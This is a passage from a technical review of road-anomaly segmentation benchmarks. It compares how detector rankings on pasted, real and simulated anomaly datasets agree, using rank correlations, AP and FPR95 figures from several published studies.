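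When told to replace a car with, say, a penguin, the generator sometimes painted another car. Ilyas and colleagues found these cases with a second model and restored the original photograph, which left them with 11% fewer anomalies than attempts. This kept the labels correct but removed a possible control from the training data. Repainted cars, labelled as cars, would have taught the detector that an edited object is not necessarily an unknown one.

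## Method rankings on pasted and on photographed anomalies

A developer who compares detectors on pasted objects hopes that the best one will also do best on real photographs. Checking whether it does requires scores for the same detectors on both kinds of image, which few published tables include. The cleanest comparison is still the one by Blum and colleagues from 2019, because they built every anomaly score on the same network architecture.

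### Eleven scores from 2019

Their eleven scores, excluding the random baseline, rank as follows. The d² column gives the squared difference between the Lost and Found rank and the Static rank.

| Score | AP, Lost and Found | AP, Static | Rank, Lost and Found | Rank, Static | d² | Rank, Web March | Rank, Web June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 34.3 | 31.3 | 1 | 7 | 36 | 8 | 4 |
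| Void as an extra class | 10.3 | 45.0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bayesian DeepLab (dropout) | 9.8 | 48.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Learned density, weighted layers | 4.7 | 57.2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Learned density, minimum over layers | 4.3 | 62.1 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.5 | 44.0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Learned density, single layer | 3.0 | 40.9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 15.4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
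| Maximum softmax | 1.8 | 12.9 | 9 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Entropy training on void pixels | 1.7 | 27.5 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbours, relative to class | 0.8 | 15.8 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 11 |

The d² values add up to 78, so the rank agreement between Static and Lost and Found is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 78 / (11 × 120) = 0.65.

For Web, the squared differences add up to 108 in March and 68 in June, which gives 0.51 and 0.69.

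Dirichlet DeepLab accounts for 36 of the 78. This network predicts a spread of possible class probabilities and learns to widen it on void pixels. It ranks first on Lost and Found, with an AP of 34.3 against 10.3 for the runner-up, but seventh on Static. Blum and colleagues suggest that it can distinguish anomalies from surroundings that merely look unfamiliar, which helps in streets unlike those of Cityscapes. They also report that its training was often unstable, so another run might have ranked differently. The minimum variant of learned density ranks first on Static but fifth on Lost and Found, with an AP of 4.3.

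With only eleven methods, a single one can change these coefficients a good deal. Without Dirichlet DeepLab, agreement with Lost and Found rises to 0.78 for Static, 0.71 for Web March and 0.73 for Web June. The main outlier in Web June is entropy training on void pixels, which ranks third there and tenth on Lost and Found. Removing only that method would raise the June agreement to 0.95, because the other ten come in almost the same order on both sets. Dropping a method after seeing the results would bias the comparison, so these higher figures only illustrate how sensitive the coefficients are.

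The choice of metric matters too. By FPR95, Dirichlet DeepLab is last on Lost and Found instead of first, at 47.4%. The minimum density score is third on Static and ninth on Lost and Found. Agreement with Lost and Found by FPR95 is 0.52 for Static, 0.52 for Web March and 0.84 for Web June. (These figures cover ten scores, because one of the nearest-neighbour scores never reached 95% recall.)

By either metric, the method rankings on Web came closer to those on real photographs after the blending improved in June. This fits the evidence that some detectors had been responding to blending traces in March.

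### How well real test sets agree with each other

Different sets of real photographs also rank detectors differently, so an agreement of 0.65 should be compared with how well those sets agree with each other.

Chan and colleagues tested ten methods on four sets with real anomalies. Two of the four come from the same recordings: the Fishyscapes selection from Lost and Found, which is scored on the full frame, and the original Lost and Found test images, scored on the road alone. Rank agreement by AP is as follows:

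| | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 0.44 | | |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
| Original Lost and Found, road only | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

For RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the squared rank differences add up to 92, so ρ = 1 − 552/990 = 0.44. Two methods account for 72 of the 92. Image resynthesis ranks third on RoadAnomaly21 and ninth on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and these ranks are reversed for the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a pixel's features lie from those of the known classes.

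Even on the two sets from the same recordings, the method rankings agree only at 0.62. Image resynthesis ranks ninth on the Fishyscapes version, with an AP of 5.1, and fourth on the original version, with an AP of 57.1.

The real sets don't agree more closely by other metrics. By FPR95, agreement with Fishyscapes Lost and Found is 0.35, 0.42 and 0.66 for the other three sets. Chan and colleagues also report an F1 score that counts detected and missed objects instead of pixels. By that score, agreement between RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found is 0.38, slightly lower than by AP.

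Among the pasted sets, Static (0.65) and Web June (0.69) agree with Lost and Found at least as well as any of the three real sets does, and Web March (0.51) falls within the real sets' range. The comparison is rough because Chan and colleagues tested a different selection of methods and used the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

The results for feature density show why a single real set is a poor check on rankings from pasted anomalies. Two variants of learned density lead on Static but do badly on Lost and Found, which seems to count against the pasted images. Learned density's rank also varied among real sets in the tests by Chan and colleagues: it was fourth of ten on RoadAnomaly21, third on the original Lost and Found images, seventh on the Fishyscapes version and last on RoadObstacle21. A developer who checked only RoadAnomaly21 would have had much less reason to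 doubt the Static result.

Rank agreement also doesn't measure how much performance is lost by choosing the wrong method. Picking the 2019 score that did best on Static would have given an AP of 4.3 on Lost and Found, 30 points below the best available. Picking by Web June would have given 10.3, a loss of 24 points. Choosing by the wrong real dataset can also lead to large losses. Maximised entropy and SynBoost swap places between RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and the wrong choice loses 29 points on the first and 21 on the second.

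In relative terms, though, choosing a detector on the pasted set, Static, led to a larger loss. The detector chosen on Static reached an eighth of the best AP on Lost and Found, whereas each detector chosen on one real set reached about two thirds of the best AP on the other. This difference depends heavily on Dirichlet DeepLab, without which the loss from choosing on Static would be six points.

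### What ten or eleven methods can establish

None of these coefficients is precise. A rough confidence interval comes from Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n methods. For Static and Lost and Found, z is 0.77 and the standard error is 1/√8 = 0.35. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.77 ± 0.69, or 0.07 to 1.46, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.07 and 0.90. The other intervals are just as wide:

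| Comparison | Methods | ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static and Lost and Found | 11 | 0.65 | 0.07 to 0.90 |
| Web March and Lost and Found | 11 | 0.51 | −0.13 to 0.85 |
| Web June and Lost and Found | 11 | 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.91 |
| RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 10 | 0.44 | −0.26 to 0.84 |
| RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 10 | 0.60 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| RoadAnomaly21 and original Lost and Found | 10 | 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.95 |

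The intervals all overlap almost completely. The data suggest that the method ranking on Static is related to the ranking on Lost and Found, but they can't show whether Static agrees with real photographs better or worse than a second set of real photographs would.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes the methods are independent. Five of the eleven scores from 2019 measure feature density, three of those use the same kind of density model, and two others are computed from the same softmax output. Anything that improves one of the three scores with similar density models will probably improve the other two, so there are fewer than eleven independent observations.

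Each comparison would need about 250 unrelated methods to distinguish an agreement of 0.6 from one of 0.7, so adding more methods would help only slowly. Comparing the same detectors on all the sets is a better use of effort, because the selection of methods would then not differ between comparisons.

### The same detectors on Static and two real sets

Yan and Elger's results allow such a comparison for newer detectors. They cover Static and Fishyscapes Lost and Found, both on the validation images, and RoadAnomaly, an older collection of 60 photographs from the web. RoadAnomaly21 grew out of that collection and takes about a third of its images from it.

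| Detector | Outlier training | AP, Static | AP, Lost and Found | AP, RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 95.2 | 69.4 | 79.7 |
| RPL | yes | 92.5 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| PEBAL | yes | 92.1 | 58.8 | 45.1 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 76.2 | 69.8 | 64.0 |
| RbA with outlier training | yes | 75.5 | 70.8 | 85.4 |
| Maximised entropy | yes | 72.9 | 41.3 | – |
| SynBoost | no | 66.4 | 60.6 | 41.8 |
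| Yan and Elger's detector | no | 65.4 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| RbA | no | 59.1 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| Maskomaly | no | 53.1 | 17.2 | 73.2 |
| Standardized max logits (SML) | no | 48.7 | 36.6 | 25.8 |
| Maximum logit | no | 28.0 | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Maximum softmax | no | 14.2 | 6.0 | 20.6 |

Mask2Anomaly is a mask-based detector, PEBAL trains the network with an extra option to abstain, and DenseHybrid combines a density model with a classifier. SML rescales the maximum logit so that scores are comparable across classes.

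Method rankings on Static and on Lost and Found have an agreement of 0.77 here. For the twelve detectors with results on all three sets, the agreement is also 0.77, compared with 0.69 between the two real sets (Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly) and 0.56 between Static and RoadAnomaly. Static is therefore about as good a guide to rankings on Lost and Found as RoadAnomaly is, but a poorer guide to rankings on RoadAnomaly than Lost and Found is.

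Most of the agreement comes from easy distinctions. The top six detectors on Static are the six that Yan and Elger list as outlier-trained, and most of them also do well on Lost and Found. The three simplest logit and softmax scores are the three lowest on both Static and RoadAnomaly, and are among the four lowest on Lost and Found. Static is therefore quite good for identifying weak detectors.

Among the six outlier-trained detectors, agreement between the rankings on Static and Lost and Found drops to 0.14, or 0.37 by FPR95. With only six detectors, the interval around 0.14 runs from −0.76 to 0.86, which is consistent with anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Four of the six also lie within 1.4 points of each other on Lost and Found, so their order there could easily change with another training run, although their scores on Static range from 75.5 to 95.2.

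Some differences in ranking are too large to explain as near-ties. PEBAL leads DenseHybrid by 16 points on Static but trails it by 11 on Lost and Found and by 19 on RoadAnomaly. The swing is larger between PEBAL and RbA without outlier training, where PEBAL leads by 33 points on Static but trails by two on Lost and Found and by 33 on RoadAnomaly.

Yan and Elger mark only Maskomaly's results as reproduced. The detectors also use different segmentation networks, so the table compares complete published systems rather than the individual ideas behind them. A developer choosing among finished systems would still face these ranking reversals.

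### RPL against RbA

In a more controlled comparison, De Jorge and colleagues ran the original code of RPL and RbA with its default settings and changed only the objects used for outlier training. They tried pasted COCO objects, generated COCO objects, and generated objects of 25 other kinds more likely to appear in a street.

| Detector | Training objects | Static | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly |
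|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | none | 13.9 | 1.6 | 53.0 | 45.2 | 15.0 |
| RPL | pasted COCO | 89.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 94.3 | 59.2 |
| RPL | generated COCO | 95.1 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 92.3 | 64.2 |
| RPL | generated street objects | 94.4 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 69.4 |
| RbA | none | 59.2 | 61.0 | 86.9 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| RbA | pasted COCO | 72.2 | 70.9 | 91.1 | 98.2 | 83.4 |

With pasted COCO objects as training data, RPL beats RbA by 17 AP points on Static but trails it on all four real sets, by 4 points on RoadObstacle21, 12 to 13 on Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly21, and 24 on RoadAnomaly. A developer who relied on Static would therefore choose the detector with the lower AP on all four. RoadAnomaly21 and RoadAnomaly share images, so the four results are not fully independent.

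The reversal appears only after outlier training. Without this training, RPL is behind RbA on all five sets, including Static. Training on pasted objects raises RPL by 76 points on Static and RbA by 13. It also improves RPL on the real photographs, for example from 1.6 to 58.4 on Lost and Found, so the benefit extends well beyond Static. However, RPL overtakes RbA only on Static.

RPL's lead over RbA on Static is just as large when both detectors train on generated COCO objects, so paste marks in the training images can't fully explain it. RbA remains ahead on Lost and Found, by 78.9 to 69.2, and on both SegmentMeIfYouCan sets.

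FPR95 weakens the case against Static, because by this metric RPL also beats RbA on Lost and Found, wrongly flagging 3.2% of normal pixels against RbA's 8.7%. On RoadAnomaly21, RbA is better by FPR95 too, at 5.4% against RPL's 18.1%.

Results for the same detector also vary between papers. Yan and Elger list an AP of 70.6 for RPL on Lost and Found, which is 12 points higher than de Jorge and colleagues measured and nearly the same as RbA's 70.8. The gap between the two detectors on Lost and Found may therefore depend on the training run or the implementation. On RoadAnomaly, RbA still leads RPL by 14 points in Yan and Elger's figures.

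### Choosing training data by the score on Static

Developers also use test sets to choose between versions of one detector, such as RPL trained on different objects. Test sets with pasted anomalies and those with real ones all support the same broad conclusion that RPL performs far better with any of the three kinds of outlier training than with none.

Which kind of outlier object works best depends on the test set. Switching from pasted to generated COCO objects raises RPL's score by 5.5 points on Static but lowers it by 10.3 on RoadAnomaly21. FPR95 rises from 18.1% to 46.8% on RoadAnomaly21, although it falls from 1.2% to 0.5% on Static. A developer looking only at Static would see an improvement on both metrics.

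The improvement on Static carries over to two of the four real sets. The same switch also helps RPL on Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly, but it lowers RPL's score by 2 points on RoadObstacle21 and also hurts it on RoadAnomaly21. Oddly, RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21 give opposite results even though they share some photographs. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the strong domain shift in RoadAnomaly21 limits the benefit of more realistic training objects, but RoadAnomaly's photographs also come from the web, and RPL improved there.

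The third training option is stronger evidence against relying on Static. Generated street objects give RPL a score of 94.4 on Static, 0.7 points less than generated COCO objects, so a developer choosing by Static scores would reject them. Yet they are better on all four real sets, by 5 points on Lost and Found, 10 on RoadAnomaly21, 1 on RoadObstacle21 and 5 on RoadAnomaly. A difference of 0.7 points on 30 images is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

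### Does Static still separate the best detectors?

For detectors with outlier training, the ranking on pasted anomalies mostly does not carry over to photographed ones. This had begun to show by 2021, when *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, which introduced PEBAL, listed the Fishyscapes leaderboard for the hidden images. A network with an extra output for outliers almost solved Static, where the anomalies are pasted, with an AP of 96.76 and an FPR95 of 0.29%. On the real photographs of Lost and Found, the same network had an AP of 31.31 and an FPR95 of 19.02%.

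*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* lists SML, which needs no outlier training, at 52.1 on Static and 31.7 on Lost and Found. The paper labels its older results "validation", but several of the softmax figures match those that Blum and colleagues published for the benchmark, so the older results probably come from the hidden images as well. If so, the outlier network leads SML by 45 points on Static but has no lead on Lost and Found.

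Detectors may rank differently on the 30 public images of Static than on the 1,000 hidden ones. DenseHybrid leads maximised entropy 76.2 to 72.9 in Yan and Elger's validation results, but trails it 80.2 to 86.5 in what appear to be the hidden-image results.

A small change to a method can also improve its results on photographed anomalies while worsening them on pasted ones. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) tested two scoring rules on the same trained network, so training differences cannot explain the gap between them. Multiplying the network's outlier probability by a second, softmax-based term raised AP on Lost and Found from 21.2 to 30.9 and cut FPR95 from 36.9% to 22.2%. On Static, the same step lowered AP from 86.2 to 84.0 and raised FPR95 from 2.4% to 10.3%. Anyone who chose the scoring rule using Static would have picked the one that did clearly worse on the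 real images in Lost and Found.

More recent detectors have so little room left on Static that large improvements elsewhere barely register:

| Comparison | AP, Static | AP, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL, then RPL | 92.1, then 92.5 | 58.8, then 70.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly, then VL-Anomaly | 90.4, then 90.7 | 46.0, then 69.5 |
| RPL, then OoDDINO | 92.5, then 95.3 | 70.6, then 93.1 |

VL-Anomaly, the detector from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, adds text-based knowledge of the known classes to Mask2Anomaly, partly to suppress false alarms on sky and vegetation. Its AP rises by 23.5 points on Lost and Found but by only 0.3 on Static. Similarly, *OoDDINO* improves on RPL by 22.5 points on Lost and Found and 2.8 on Static.

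VL-Anomaly does less well on FPR95, where it is worse than Mask2Anomaly on both Static (2.3% vs. 1.9%) and Lost and Found (8.4% vs. 4.4%). Static can therefore still reveal some differences between strong detectors, but they are tiny, and the set has only 30 images. Without the Lost and Found result, nobody could tell whether a difference of 0.4 percentage points mattered.

A method with a high AP on Static can also perform poorly on a particular real set. The VL-Anomaly paper reruns ODIN, an older method that softens the softmax probabilities before computing the confidence. ODIN's AP is 82.3 on Static. On the real sets, it is 91.5 on RoadAnomaly21 but 1.4 on Lost and Found, not far above the 0.3 of a random score.

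Scores on Static can fail to reflect an improvement even when they are far from the maximum. Yan and Elger's detector, which scores 65.35 on Static, uses text prompts to check suspicious regions. Adding descriptions of unusual objects to these prompts raised its AP on Lost and Found from 67.41 to 75.01, but changed neither AP nor FPR95 on Static. The prompts affect only regions that the detector finds within the outline of the road, whereas Static's objects can appear almost anywhere.

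Shoeb and colleagues left Static out of their 2025 comparison because its pasted objects resemble those used in outlier training. The rankings support that decision for detectors trained that way. The case for leaving Static out is weaker for the seven detectors that Yan and Elger list without outlier training. Their scores on Static range from 14 to 66, and they rank in a similar order on Lost and Found, with an agreement of 0.79.

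Switching to the real photographs in Lost and Found won't solve the problem for long either. OoDDINO already has an AP of 93.12 and an FPR95 of 0.06% there, so later detectors have about as little room to improve as they had on the pasted anomalies after PEBAL.

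## Objects rendered in a simulator: StreetHazards and later sets

Hendrycks and colleagues rendered the anomalies in StreetHazards together with the surrounding street to avoid the cues that give away a pasted object. Several larger simulated sets have followed. But the streets in these sets are also artificial, and most of the sets require a network trained in the same simulator.

### How StreetHazards is made

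The streets come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a game engine, the Unreal Engine. Hendrycks and colleagues divided six of its towns among three sets of images:

| Images | Towns | Number of images | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 5,125 | none |
| Validation | 1 | 1,031 | none |
| Test | 2 | 1,500 | yes |

The anomalies in StreetHazards are 250 3D models from two existing collections, the Digimation Model Bank Library and ShapeNetSem. Each model is in the scene before the engine renders the image, so its lighting changes with the time of day, cloud and rain, like that of everything else in the street. The work took several months because the makers had to customise both the engine and the simulator.

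Even with a shared renderer, other cues can reveal which objects were inserted. The anomalies come from different collections of 3D models than CARLA's own cars and buildings, so their surfaces could be coarser or more detailed, and a detector might respond to that difference. Inserting an ordinary car from the anomalies' collections would test this, much as Loiseau and colleagues did with generated cars.

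A more obvious weakness is the placement of the objects, which the makers concede may be unnatural. Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* that most of the objects are in places that don't matter for safety, such as the background or areas where nobody can drive. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *AD4AD*. A detector that searches only the road would therefore miss many of these anomalies, although it might work well in a car.

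### Fire trucks as anomalies

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports 250 types of anomaly for StreetHazards and 12 for Fishyscapes. The comparison is unfair because the 250 are individual 3D models, while the 12 are classes that each contain many different objects. The published list of models includes about a hundred kinds of object, still far more than any other early test set had. They range from mice, harps and bathtubs to whales, pirate ships and a lunar module.

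The list also includes fire trucks, trailers, military trucks, dump trucks, tractors and motorcycles, although "vehicle" is one of the twelve classes the network learns. The makers kept these vehicles but left out playground equipment and most trees because CARLA already contains such things. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a fire truck is not an anomaly because it fits "vehicle". Maag and colleagues' wider definition also covers members of a known class that look very different from those in the training data, so a fire truck could qualify if the training towns contain only cars.

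The labels affect the scores because a network that confidently recognises a fire truck as a vehicle gives it a low anomaly score, which counts as a mistake. FPR95 is especially sensitive to such cases, since its threshold must be low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. Suppose that in one test image in ten, the only anomaly is a vehicle with a doubtful label, and that a detector wrongly flags 90% of normal pixels in these images but 10% in the others. Its average FPR95 is then 18%, almost double what it would be without the doubtful images. If its AP is 1 on these images and 20 on the others, its average AP only falls to 18.1. The list of models doesn't show how many test images contain such vehicles, so the size of the effect is unknown.

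### Training and testing in the same simulated world

Researchers usually train a new network on the StreetHazards training images before testing it on the dataset's anomalies. For a network trained on Cityscapes, the whole simulated street would differ from the training images, and the list of classes would be different too. A StreetHazards score therefore measures how well a method works when all the data come from CARLA. It doesn't show how a network trained on real roads would respond to a rendered anomaly, or how a network trained in CARLA would respond to a real one.

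This makes disagreements with real test sets hard to interpret. On Fishyscapes, the same trained network can run on both Static and Lost and Found, so a change in ranking must come from the images. Between StreetHazards and a real set, the network, its training data and often its class list change too. But if two methods keep their order through all these changes, the order probably reflects something about the methods themselves.

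Some papers have nevertheless relied on StreetHazards alone. Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes*, motivate their detector, PAnS, with the dangers that unknown objects pose to machines in the real world. PAnS learns one typical feature vector per class and flags pixels that resemble none of them. They claim a new state of the art based only on experiments with StreetHazards. Even on that dataset, PAnS has a better (lower) FPR95 than SynthCP, an image resynthesis method (23.2% against 28.4%), but a worse AP (8.8 against 9.3).

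### Six methods on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

Hendrycks and colleagues paired StreetHazards with BDD-Anomaly, a set of real photographs, and tested six methods on both. One of them, "confidence branch", adds an output trained to estimate the network's confidence. Another, "background class", uses the probability of the leftover class as the anomaly score. A third, the autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs the image, then scores each pixel by how much it differs from the original.

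| Method | AP, StreetHazards | AP, BDD-Anomaly | FPR95, StreetHazards | FPR95, BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 10.6 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 14.0 |
| Dropout | 7.5 | 4.3 | 79.4 | 16.6 |
| Maximum softmax | 6.6 | 3.7 | 33.7 | 24.5 |
| Background class | 4.5 | 1.1 | 69.0 | 40.1 |
| Autoencoder | 2.2 | 0.7 | 91.7 | 74.1 |
| Confidence branch | 1.5 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 25.6 |

Maximum logit scores best on both sets by both metrics, so a developer who picked the top method on the rendered anomalies would also have picked the best of the six for the real ones.

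The rest of the order agrees less well. By either metric the squared rank differences add up to 12, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 12 / (6 × 35) = 0.66.

This is within the range found between different sets of real photographs, but with only six methods, a random order would do at least as well about one time in eleven.

For each metric, the rankings on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly differ mostly because of one method. By FPR95, dropout ranks fifth on StreetHazards and second on BDD-Anomaly. By AP, the confidence branch ranks last on StreetHazards and third on BDD-Anomaly. Under either metric, the other five methods rank in the same order on both datasets.

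Oddly, dropout has the second-best AP on StreetHazards despite its poor FPR95. It must give high scores to some anomalous pixels and such low scores to others that detecting 95% of them also flags most normal pixels. Doubtful vehicles could cause this pattern, but they should also raise the FPR95 of maximum logit, which is only a third of dropout's.

Comparing results on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly does not isolate the effect of rendering, because the datasets also contain different kinds of anomalies. BDD-Anomaly uses real scenes, and its anomalies are motorcycles, bicycles and trains, which are ordinary sights on a road, whereas StreetHazards places strange objects, such as a whale, in artificial scenes. A change in a method's rank could come from either difference. Trains are probably also rare in BDD-Anomaly's test set, since the BDD100K collection contains only 180 of them, compared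 with 10,229 bicycles and 4,296 motorcycles.

Some scores on BDD-Anomaly are also close to chance, which is an AP of about 0.8 by the makers' figures. The autoencoder scores 0.7 and the background class 1.1.

Hendrycks and colleagues average their metrics over images because the pixels of the whole set did not fit in memory. This can hide the fact that a detector's scores aren't comparable between images. For example, a detector might score two equally large images with equally large anomalies differently. In the first, normal pixels score between 0 and 1 and the anomaly scores 2. In the second, perhaps a darker scene, normal pixels score between 3 and 4 and the anomaly scores 5. Each image has a perfect FPR95 of 0% on its own. But with one threshold for both, catching both anomalies means flagging every normal pixel in the second image, so FPR95 is 50%. A car would normally use one fixed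 threshold, and per-image averages don't show how well a detector works with one.

### Later detectors on rendered and real anomalies

Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They combined three anomaly scores (maximum softmax, softmax entropy and maximum logit) with four ways of making predictions: a single network, an ensemble of five networks, one network with five output heads, and their own method, MOoSe. MOoSe adds output heads that take in different amounts of the surrounding image and pools their predictions. They tested the twelve resulting variants with two network designs, DeepLabV3 and PSPNet.

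By AP, the variants come in almost the same order on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. Rank agreement is 0.97 with DeepLabV3 and 0.93 with PSPNet. By FPR95, it is 0.15 and −0.11, so the order on one set says practically nothing about the order on the other. The results for single networks show where much of this comes from:

| Network | Score | AP, StreetHazards | AP, BDD-Anomaly | FPR95, StreetHazards | FPR95, BDD-Anomaly |
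|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | Maximum softmax | 9.1 | 7.0 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| DeepLabV3 | Softmax entropy | 11.9 | 10.2 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| DeepLabV3 | Maximum logit | 13.6 | 10.7 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| PSPNet | Maximum softmax | 9.7 | 6.8 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| PSPNet | Softmax entropy | 12.3 | 9.9 | 21.8 | 21.7 |
| PSPNet | Maximum logit | 13.4 | 10.7 | 27.7 | 16.8 |

With both DeepLabV3 and PSPNet, maximum logit has the worst FPR95 of the three scores on StreetHazards and the best on BDD-Anomaly. The differences on StreetHazards are small with DeepLabV3, but with PSPNet, maximum logit is about six points behind on StreetHazards and five points ahead on BDD-Anomaly.

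The StreetHazards result does not recur on two further sets of real photographs. On RoadAnomaly, maximum logit again has the lowest FPR95 of the three, at 39.0% against 51.3% for maximum softmax. On Lost and Found, all three are within 0.2 points of each other. A developer who rejected maximum logit because of its false alarms on StreetHazards would have done much worse on two of the three real sets and no better on the third.

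Yet in the earlier tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, maximum logit had the best FPR95 on StreetHazards too. Those tests also used PSPNet, but with a larger feature extractor. The FPR95 ranking on StreetHazards can evidently change with the network, so rendering is not the only possible cause of a different ranking.

The results for the network with five output heads suggest the same thing. With DeepLabV3, it has a lower FPR95 than the single network on StreetHazards for all three scores, but a higher one on BDD-Anomaly, by roughly three to five points. With PSPNet, all six differences are reversed. A general difference between rendered and real anomalies does not easily explain this reversal. Ordinary variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, since each set requires newly trained networks.

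The high agreement by AP also calls for some caution, because the twelve variants are built from only three scores and are far from independent. Most of the agreement comes from maximum softmax doing worst everywhere. But the gain from MOoSe does carry over to the other datasets. With DeepLabV3 and maximum logit, it raises AP from 13.6 to 15.2 on StreetHazards and from 10.7 to 12.5 on BDD-Anomaly. On Lost and Found, with another network, AP rises from 10.3 to 13.6. In this case, testing on StreetHazards led to the right decision about whether to add the extra heads.

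Cen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Synergizes with Memory*, compare more varied methods. Their own detector, CosMe, checks how far a pixel's features are from stored examples of known scenes, and also how well a second network can imitate the first one there. LDN_BIN is the outlier-trained network from *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition*. Five methods have results on both StreetHazards and the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found:

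| Method | AP, StreetHazards | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, StreetHazards | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosMe | 19.7 | 50.2 | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| LDN_BIN | 18.8 | 45.7 | 30.9 | 24.0 |
| Maximum logit | 10.6 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 38.1 |
| SynthCP | 9.3 | 6.5 | 28.4 | 46.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 6.6 | 6.0 | 33.7 | 45.6 |

The methods rank in the same order by AP on StreetHazards and Lost and Found, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Agreement drops to 0.5 when they are ranked by FPR95, mainly because LDN_BIN is fourth on StreetHazards and second on Lost and Found. Four of the methods also have results on RoadAnomaly, where their AP order is the same except that SynthCP moves ahead of maximum logit by 0.4 points.

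CosMe's first place on StreetHazards depends on the network. The figures above are for DeepLabV3+, but the older methods in the comparison mostly used PSPNet. With PSPNet, CosMe's AP is 16.8, below LDN_BIN's, and its FPR95 is 23.2%. The difference in CosMe's AP between the two networks is larger than the difference in AP between SynthCP and maximum logit in the table.

Agreement by AP is fair to excellent in all three comparisons. FPR95 is less dependable, though it matters more to someone who needs to catch nearly every obstacle.

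### Rendered obstacles for a network trained on real roads

CARLA-WildLife, by Maag and colleagues, is closer to the test that a developer with a finished network would want. It has 26 simulated video sequences with 18 types of object, including dogs, canoes and traffic cones, all on the street. Maag and colleagues also recorded a real counterpart, Street Obstacle Sequences, which has 20 sequences, 13 types of object and 1,129 labelled frames. In these sequences, a vehicle approaches objects such as bags, balls and scooters from 20 metres away.

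They then ran a single detector, a maximised-entropy network, on both sets. It had been trained only on real photographs, using Cityscapes with COCO objects as outliers.

| | CARLA-WildLife (rendered) | Street Obstacle Sequences (real) |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 79.5 | 85.6 |
| FPR95 | 1.38% | 1.26% |
| Objects mostly missed by the tracker | 8 of 62 | 3 of 26 |
| Threshold chosen for the anomaly score | 0.81 | 0.72 |

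The results for rendered and real objects are close, even though the network had never seen a simulated street. The tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame, missed 13% of the rendered objects and 12% of the real ones in most of their frames. This may be partly because the evaluation concentrates on the road, and a simulated road surface probably looks more familiar to the network than simulated houses and trees would.

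Results from one detector aren't enough to tell whether the two sets would rank several detectors in the same order. The sets also contain different objects, so the averages may be similar only because opposite errors cancel out. For instance, rendered objects may be easier to find, while the simulated street may make the network less certain.

Maag and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each set, and the one for the rendered images was higher (last row of the table). A developer who used the simulation threshold of 0.81 on real streets, instead of 0.72, would flag fewer pixels and miss more of the obstacles.

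The detector also has a filter that removes likely false alarms. Maag and colleagues trained it on each set and tested it on the other. Detection of whole objects was better on the rendered set, with an average F1 score of 45.5, and they conclude that training the filter on real images and testing on rendered ones works better than the reverse. That doesn't quite follow, because the two results come from different test sets, and the rendered objects may be easier to separate from false alarms.

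The real sequences are still in use. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) tests its detector on them and on the related Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences, which show moving objects such as dogs and rolling balls. Maag and colleagues released the Wuppertal videos unlabeled, but 938 frames now have labels.

### AnoVox and the definition of normal

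*AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator for a different reason, to control what the training data contain. Nobody can check that a huge collection of real driving data contains no cows, for example, so a detector trained on it may already have seen the supposed anomalies. Bogdoll and colleagues define normality by the recording vehicle and its behaviour, the places and weather, and the other road users. They then use CARLA to generate training data that contain nothing outside that definition.

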